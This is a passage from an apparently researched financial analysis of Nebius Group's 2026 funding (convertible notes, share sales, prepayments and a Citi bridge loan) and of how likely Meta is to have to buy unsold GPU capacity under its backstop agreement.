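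But Nebius had already told investors on its November 2025 earnings call that it would use corporate debt, asset-backed financing and equity to pay for its growth in 2026 (Nebius, 2025). Companies also usually publish important news before they sell securities, because buyers could otherwise complain that the seller had withheld it. One would therefore expect a note sale straight after a large contract even if the contract made little difference to demand for the notes.

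Nebius had done the same thing six months earlier, when it priced $2.75 billion of notes on 10 September 2025, two days after the date of its Microsoft contract. Interest rates then were similar to those of March 2026.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, at pricing | $1.375 billion | 1.00% | 2030 |
| September 2025, at pricing | $1.375 billion | 2.75% | 2032 |
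| March 2026 | $2.59 billion | 1.25% | 2031 |
| March 2026 | $1.75 billion | 2.625% | 2033 |
| August 2026 | $3.45 billion | 0.50% | 2030 |
| August 2026 | $2.3 billion | 4.50% | 2034 |

The rates do not show that the Meta agreement made borrowing cheaper, but rates alone are a poor measure because conversion prices and final repayments also affect the cost. The September notes also do not show what Nebius would have paid without a big customer, because it had just signed Microsoft. The amount Nebius could sell at one time changed more clearly.

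A higher share price may have been the larger benefit. Nebius shares closed at $116.33 on 17 March, about 23% above what Nvidia had paid. If holders converted all the March notes, Nebius would issue about 23.8 million shares. If the conversion prices had been set at the same percentage premiums over Nvidia's price, it would issue about 29.2 million. The higher price could therefore spare existing shareholders up to 5.4 million new shares, but the Meta agreement can account for only part of that difference. News of Nvidia's investment probably lifted the price as well, and Nvidia may have bought at a discount.

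### The notes of August and the share sales

Nebius returned to the same investors in August. It first proposed selling $4.5 billion of notes, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Upsizes Convertible Note Sale to $5 Billion for AI Buildout*, and closed the sale at $5.75 billion. The notes carry about $121 million in interest a year, most of it on the $2.3 billion due in 2034.

The case for crediting Meta with this financing is weaker, because five months had passed since the agreement and investors had newer reasons to lend. Nebius had just reported second-quarter revenue of $582 million, up 454% from a year earlier and above analysts' expectations, according to Webull. GPU rental prices had also risen steeply.

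At the same time, Nebius gave some holders of older notes about 15.8 million shares to cancel $800 million of debt, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nebius Group’s Upsized US$5.75 Billion Convertible Senior Notes Offering* (2026). The exchange raised no cash, but it shows how expensive low-interest debt can be. Nebius cancelled roughly $51 of debt for each share, and by late October each share was worth about $159, or $2.5 billion in total.

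Nebius also sells new shares for cash, and probably raised about $2.8 billion this way in the second quarter. In November 2025, it announced a programme to sell up to 25 million shares on the open market whenever it needed money. The announcement came on the same day as that of its first Meta contract, four months before the second. At the share price of 17 March, the full programme would have raised $2.9 billion. As with the notes, any help from Meta would have come through the share price, which many other things also affected during the quarter.

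### Whether Meta prepays

Prepayments bear no interest and do not dilute shareholders, so they are cheaper than any of the funding above. Nebius held almost $6 billion of them at the end of June 2026, up from $4.78 billion three months earlier. Nebius earns this money only by delivering the service, and *Deferred Revenue, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that the balance includes amounts Nebius may have to refund.

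Nebius has not announced a prepayment by Meta under the March agreement, but some evidence suggests there is one. Boroditsky said in May that the largest technology companies were among the customers paying in advance. Nebius attributes most of the balance to "strategic customer agreements", which could describe its deals with both Microsoft and Meta. Nebius had also collected the $4.78 billion before it signed the four large AI-company deals of the second quarter.

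But the Meta agreement was only 18 days old at the end of March. Microsoft's contract is older, and its basic value of $17.4 billion exceeds the $12 billion of Meta's dedicated capacity, so it could explain most of the balance. Meta may also have prepaid under its first contract but not its second. The public evidence doesn't show what share of the $9 billion, if any, came from the March agreement.

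AI companies have meanwhile become much more willing to pay in advance. About 70% of Nebius's second-quarter deals included prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026). Eastmoney reported that prepayments on contracts signed in the third quarter covered more than 100% of the related capital expenditure, compared with 50% to 60% a quarter earlier.

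The GPU shortage is the obvious explanation. The backstop might have helped a little, because a seller with a guaranteed buyer can hold out for better terms. But it would have helped only with the clusters it covers, and Nebius has not said whether any of the prepaid contracts use those clusters.

### The Citi loan

Nebius signed the $3.5 billion loan on 17 October 2026, and it falls due 364 days later. It is a bridge loan, which a borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. The interest rate starts at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR and rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days, to a maximum of 3.50 points above SOFR.

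The increases give Nebius a mild incentive to repay early, because they would add only about $13 million to the interest if it drew the full amount at once and kept it to the end. The due date of 16 October 2027 puts far more pressure on Nebius.

Citi has security over substantially all the assets of three borrowers, with exceptions that Nebius has not published. Sean lists the borrowers as Nebius B.V., Nebius Inc. and the Dutch parent company. Nebius Inc. appears to be the subsidiary that signed with Meta, since Nebius's *Commercial Agreement with Meta* (2026) names the signatory as Nebius, Inc. If the exceptions do not cover the March agreement with Meta, Citi has a claim on Nebius's rights under it and would be the first lender known to have taken security over the agreement.

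Even so, Citi would not be relying on Meta as the July banks rely on their customer, because Nebius owes the debt itself and has pledged much more than one contract. The arrangement could also complicate later loans. To move a dedicated order into a separate borrowing company, Nebius would probably need Citi to release the order, or would have to repay Citi first. Nebius can repay early without a penalty, which suggests that both sides expected such a move.

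### The fall in CoreWeave's bonds

The loan came at a bad time for neoclouds. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 25% in the five trading days to 16 October, and the yield on one of its bonds briefly passed 16%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at the current price, so the yield rises when the price falls. The average yield on bonds from companies with low credit ratings was 8.41% that week, the highest in 18 months.

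CoreWeave does not pay more on bonds it has already sold, but buyers of a new bond would compare it with the old ones and ask for a similar return. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that investors also treat CoreWeave as an early warning for AI companies in general.

CoreWeave had $103.7 billion of contracted revenue still to earn at the end of June, almost three times as much as Nebius. Reuters reported in *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) that its shares and bonds kept falling, although its chief executive pointed to its strong backlog. Large contracts evidently do not guarantee cheap general borrowing. They help most when a lender has a direct claim on the customer's payments, as in the July loan.

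Nebius could still borrow from Citi at roughly 7%, if SOFR was near the level implied by The Next Web's July figure. Comparing this with CoreWeave's 15% or 16% would make Nebius look better than it should, because Citi's loan lasts less than a year and is secured on most of the borrowers' assets. Nebius shares fell 7.3% on the day of the announcement, according to Dow Jones' *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026), but were still up 90% for the year.

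Nebius's reason for borrowing for such a short time is open to dispute. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) argues that neoclouds now take short-term loans because long-term refinancing has become the bottleneck. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the day Nebius announced the loan that demand for capital far exceeded supply, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)获花旗35亿美元贷款* (2026). Nebius said the loan gave it more flexibility over the timing and structure of longer-term financing.

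Nebius's explanation is partly believable. Although it signed the day after CoreWeave's five-day fall, it had presumably begun negotiating earlier, and only two months before signing it had sold notes that run until 2034. But flexibility is most useful to a borrower that dislikes the terms offered on long-term debt, and Nebius still has to find the $3.5 billion within a year.

Loans against Meta's dedicated orders could supply much of it. If banks lent about 26% of contract value, as they did in July, the full $12 billion would support $3.1 billion in loans. But banks would probably wait for delivery before lending. Under the hypothetical schedule used earlier, with four quarterly tranches, three tranches would have been running for at least three months when the Citi loan falls due, enough to support about $2.3 billion in loans. A three-month delay would reduce that to two tranches and about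 $1.6 billion.

Replacing the loan with ordinary debt could be expensive. Interest on $3.5 billion would be about $245 million a year at 7% and $525 million at 15%. Nebius's interest expense was already $112.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its operating profit of $50.4 million, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026).

### The money raised and the money needed

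In March, a Nebius executive called the company "well-funded" for its 2026 spending plan, then $16 billion to $20 billion. The plan rose to $20 billion to $25 billion by August and about $27 billion by November, so Nebius soon needed more money.

The $12.9 billion from Nvidia, noteholders and banks is almost half of the $27 billion. Share sales of $2.8 billion and prepayments of $9 billion bring the total to $24.7 billion, and Nebius began the year with $3.7 billion in cash. On these figures, it could just about cover its 2026 spending without the Citi loan, which fits its statement that the loan was meant to help with growth in 2027 and beyond.

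The 2027 budget of $40 billion to $45 billion is much larger. Nebius expects prepayments and asset-backed loans to cover 75% to 85% of it, which leaves $6 billion to $11 billion to come from its own cash, other debt or new shares. Nebius will also need money to repay Citi, unless one of the asset-backed loans replaces that debt.

Meta's agreement can supply only a modest part of the money expected from prepayments and loans. If Nebius borrowed in the same proportions as in July, all the investment-grade contracts it had announced would support at most $11.5 billion of borrowing, even with the backstop. The remaining $18.5 billion or more would have to come from prepayments and loans against newer contracts, and is about twice the prepayments expected in 2026. Customers will pay that much in advance only while GPUs are scarce. If demand weakened, Nebius would lose prepayments on new contracts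 just as it began to need Meta's backstop.

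## Whether Meta is likely to have to buy unsold capacity

Meta will probably buy little or nothing under the backstop in 2027 and 2028, because GPUs are scarce and other customers pay high prices for them. It is much more likely to have to buy capacity from about 2029, when most of the contracts that Nebius signed in 2026 will expire and Meta's obligation will still have two or three years to run.

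### The covered clusters so far

By early December 2026, neither company had announced that a covered cluster was running, that another customer had rented one, or that Meta had taken one over. On the August earnings call, Nebius's managers talked at length about prices and large contracts but not about these clusters.

Few of the covered clusters can have been open for long. Nebius called them "upcoming" in March. According to the *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, Korolenko expected to deploy the first Vera Rubin systems in late 2026 or early 2027 and to keep adding them throughout 2027. A covered cluster with these chips would barely have opened by December, so it would have had little time to stand empty.

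Meta's accounts also suggest that it had not taken over a large block of capacity by the end of September, when its maximum contingent obligation was still about $14.7 billion. After a transfer, the purchase would no longer depend on other customers, so Meta would presumably move the amount from its contingent obligation to its firm commitments.

### Demand in 2026

Nebius has reported a steep rise in what customers pay to rent a megawatt of capacity for a year.

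| Capacity | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Average across Nebius's 2026 capacity | About $12 million |
| Four contracts of one to three years, second quarter | $20 million to $25 million |
| Contracts signed in the third quarter | More than $25 million |
| Rentals of up to six months, under negotiation in August | $40 million to $50 million |

The four second-quarter contracts were with Reflection, Cohere, another US AI developer and a US quantitative trading firm. Boroditsky said that Nebius had beaten competitors to all four contracts and that each customer already had another supplier. All four customers were discussing further purchases, including Vera Rubin capacity, so they might buy capacity in the covered clusters.

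In the summer Nebius also held its first capacity auction. The winning bid was 15% above the highest price Nebius had ever charged and 20% above the prices in the other Blackwell deals it was pursuing. The six-month rentals are for Blackwell clusters too, so newer chips don't fully explain the rise in prices. But Nebius used only a small part of its capacity for the auction and the short rentals. A small auction goes to whoever needs the capacity most, so the same prices might not hold for hundreds of megawatts.

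Nebius said that it was sold out in the second quarter and could already sell its entire 2027 capacity on the terms of the four contracts. One gigawatt at $20 million a megawatt a year would bring in $40 billion over two years, about ten times the value of the four contracts, which is roughly $4 billion.

Nebius has since sold much more capacity, but far less than that. ServerNews put the contracts signed between the start of July and mid-November at more than $12 billion. At $25 million per megawatt per year and an average contract length of two years, $12 billion would pay for 240 megawatts. Nebius was deliberately holding some capacity back, so the figure does not disprove the claim about 2027, but the claim remains untested.

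Only a small part of the $12 billion seems to have been in the accounts by the end of September. Contracted revenue still to come rose by $1.2 billion in the third quarter, and Nebius recorded $981 million in revenue, so new contracts apparently added about $2.2 billion. Nebius may have signed most of the rest in the following six weeks. The $12 billion may also include contracts that the accounting measure can leave out, such as rentals of a year or less.

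The new customers are more varied than the earlier ones. Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, all established software companies, signed their first multi-year agreements with Nebius, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). These companies depend less on new investment to pay their bills than young AI developers do.

### How reliable the prices are

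All these prices come from Nebius, which benefits when customers and investors think capacity is scarce. 董's *短约还是长约？* reports that shares in Nebius and CoreWeave both jumped in the August week when the two companies promoted short contracts to investors. CoreWeave also reported much higher prices for short contracts, but it too benefits if capacity seems scarce.

Boroditsky said that one reason for holding the auction was that competitors' prices, analysts' opinions and prediction markets were "all over the place".

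Customers' prepayments are better evidence. Nebius's contract liabilities, mostly prepayments, grew by $7.83 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 金融界 reported. Contracts with a prepayment made up more than 90% of the value of its third-quarter contracts, according to 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026). Customers would be unlikely to pay for Nebius's hardware in advance if they expected GPUs to be cheap within a few months.

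Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that its cloud business, by contrast, sells most of its AI capacity on five-year contracts to make sure that revenue covers the cost of its data centres. Some customers are therefore willing to commit until 2031. Nebius could look for such customers for the covered clusters, though it would probably have to accept lower prices than it gets on shorter contracts.

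### Contracts that end before Meta's obligation

Strong demand in 2026 does not show that Nebius will sell its capacity from 2029 to 2031. If a covered cluster opens in January 2027 with a customer on a three-year contract, Nebius will need a new customer for it in January 2030, two years before Meta's obligation ends.

Nebius's backlog shows that it has sold little capacity more than four years ahead. At the end of March 2026, 32% of its contracted revenue, or about $10.7 billion, was due that far out. By the end of June, the share had reportedly dropped to 24%, or $9 billion.

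Nearly all of the drop is due to the passing of three months. The Microsoft contract and Meta's two firm contracts together average about $1.6 billion in revenue a quarter, and three months of that revenue moved inside the four-year limit. The four large contracts of the second quarter therefore added almost no revenue after June 2030.

Most of the $9 billion probably comes from Microsoft and Meta as well. On the delivery schedule used earlier, Meta's dedicated orders would account for $4.5 billion of it. Microsoft's contract, at about $3.5 billion a year, could account for most of the rest. Nebius had sold its ordinary customers almost nothing covering the last year and a half of Meta's obligation on a cluster that opens in January 2027.

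Nebius told shareholders in November that its newer contracts were longer, which narrows the gap a little. But it still used contracts of one to three years to report how long customers' payments take to cover its costs. That payback period had fallen from 22 months to 19, so Nebius could have recovered its costs on many of the covered clusters before Meta had to buy anything.

### How far prices would have to fall

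If we again assume that Meta's price is $12 million a megawatt, the market price would have to fall by 52% from $25 million before Meta became the better buyer.

Prices could fall that far without a crash, because older chips usually become cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive. The table shows what a new customer would pay for the same cluster if the price started at $25 million and fell steadily for several years.

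| Yearly fall in price | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20.3 million | $18.2 million | $16.4 million |
| 20% | $16.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.2 million |
| 30% | $12.3 million | $8.6 million | $6.0 million |

If market prices fell 10% a year, other customers would still pay more than Meta after four years. If they fell 30% a year, Nebius would earn much more by selling a cluster's capacity to Meta once a three-year contract with another customer ended. If Meta agreed to pay more than $12 million, as it might have done for newer chips, selling to Meta would become attractive to Nebius sooner.

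GPU rents have fallen faster than this before. Renting Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, cost as much as $8 an hour that year and little more than $2 by late 2024, after many more chips had come onto the market. But the Blackwell auction showed that prices can also rise as chips age.

### Meta's plan to sell spare capacity

On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell computing capacity it did not need. The plans were still in development and could change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Nebius's shares fell 12.4%, because investors worried that Meta would spend less with neoclouds and compete with them. Meta's shares rose more than 10%.

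Eight days later Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea. Dina (2026, *Zuckerberg*) quoted him as saying that selling computing power "makes sense" and noted that Meta was still one of the neoclouds' biggest customers.

Meta may have had reasons for the plan other than already having too many GPUs. When six-month rentals cost $40 million or more a megawatt, a company could earn more by renting out some of its chips than by using them for its less important work. Meta also adds capacity in very large steps, so each new data centre may have room to spare until Meta's own teams fill it.

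Meta has kept buying. Its firm commitments grew by $105 billion between the end of June and the end of September, about seven times the backstop. In the same quarter it launched its Muse models, which give it more uses for its chips and include what Meta called its first frontier model. It was also expanding Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana, which Zuckerberg said in 2025 could eventually reach five gigawatts.

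These purchases are good evidence that Meta expected to need more computing capacity, but much weaker evidence about its needs in 2030, because they would add to Meta's own surplus if its AI products disappointed.

Software improvements could also change how many GPUs Meta needs. Meta reported that Muse models had lowered the cost of processing content in offline tests, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta could then use fewer GPUs for that work or process more content.

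With a cloud business, Meta would still have to honour the backstop, but it could recover some of the cost by renting out the capacity. Suppose it had to take a cluster at $12 million a megawatt per year and could rent it out for $9 million. It would lose $3 million a megawatt, before selling costs, instead of $12 million if the GPUs sat unused. This assumes that the contract lets Meta resell the capacity and that Meta, which has no experience of running a cloud service, can find customers.

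### Other new supply

AI developers other than Meta may also compete with Nebius. An analyst on the August call noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had begun selling computing capacity at premium prices. Volozh replied that newcomers "validate the market" and do not change it for Nebius. He is probably right as long as every seller can find buyers, but newcomers would add to the competition if demand slowed.

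Volozh also said dozens of possible partners had approached Nebius since it offered to run its software in data centres that others pay for. He said they had capacity and capital but did not know how to build and sell a service. That is good for Nebius's new partnership business, but it also means a fair amount of capacity was not yet competing for customers in the summer of 2026.

The established neoclouds are growing quickly too. CoreWeave forecast capital spending of up to $39 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). Volozh said the whole market was growing by tens of gigawatts a year. Nebius's planned gigawatt for 2027 is a small share of that, so the company needs only a small share of the new demand but has little influence over prices.

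Some investors and analysts already worry about an AI investment bubble, and 董 argues that long contracts therefore offer them more certainty. Paul Meeks, head of technology research at Freedom Capital Markets, recommended a balance between stable contracts with highly rated customers and sales at market prices. Nebius has something close to this balance in the covered clusters if Meta must still buy their capacity after another customer leaves.

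Construction problems may delay a glut by keeping GPUs scarce. Local opposition to data centres in the United States, for example, can slow new sites. In the summer, a public hearing in Vineland on changes to the site that Nebius uses for Microsoft ended without a vote. Nebius expected approval and said that its deliveries were on schedule. Three months later, it disclosed the New Jersey delay.

### Three cases

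The table uses the earlier example, in which the covered capacity is worth $3 billion a year at Meta's price.

| Case | What would have to happen | Meta's bill in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | Other customers outbid Meta until its obligation ends | $0 |
| Used for leftovers | Most clusters keep their tenants, but 15% of the capacity passes to Meta with two years left | $0.9 billion |
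| Used heavily after the first contracts expire | Market prices fall below Meta's, and three-quarters of the capacity passes to Meta with two and a half years left | $5.6 billion |

Nebius could make the backstop less likely to be used by signing customers to four- or five-year contracts while prices are high. Its managers have so far preferred shorter contracts. They expect prices to stay strong, and the backstop makes shorter contracts less risky.

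Capacity is most likely to go unsold near the end of each cluster's five-year period. A transfer to Meta probably lasts for the rest of that period, so Nebius would not give up a cluster to fill a gap of a few weeks while rental prices were high. It would lose much less by transferring a cluster whose chips were four years old and wanted by few customers. Capacity might also go unsold because a cluster is in an unpopular location or its free GPUs are in blocks too small for a large training run.

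Meta could have to buy a large amount of unsold capacity if investment in AI companies falls. Prepayments protect Nebius if a young customer runs out of money during its contract, but they do not oblige anyone to renew. Meta could also have to buy a large amount if AI keeps growing but newer chips make 2027's chips much less valuable. In either case, Meta would owe these amounts only if capacity returned by another customer counts as unsold.

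Nebius might also sell capacity to Meta in a strong market, to obtain a contract that banks would readily lend against. This looks unlikely at 2026 prices. If Meta pays $12 million a megawatt, Nebius would give up more than half the available rent. Other customers' prepayments already cover the hardware, and lenders are becoming more willing to accept shorter contracts. 董 reports that in August CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for five years against customer contracts of about three years.

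The most likely outcome therefore depends on whether returned capacity counts as unsold, and the rule on this is unpublished. If it does not count, Meta will probably never have to buy any unsold capacity, because Nebius should find a first customer for nearly every cluster that opens in 2027. If it does count, Meta will more likely than not have to buy some before its obligation ends. Meta would avoid this only if other customers kept offering more than a price agreed in early 2026, even for chips that are four or five years old. Meta is less likely to have to buy a large amount than a small remainder, but a large purchase would not require rents to fall as steeply as they did for the H100.

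Outsiders reading Meta's accounts may not notice a purchase of unsold capacity. A purchase of $0.9 billion would equal 0.2% of the firm commitments Meta reported in September 2026, and one of $5.6 billion would equal little more than 1%.
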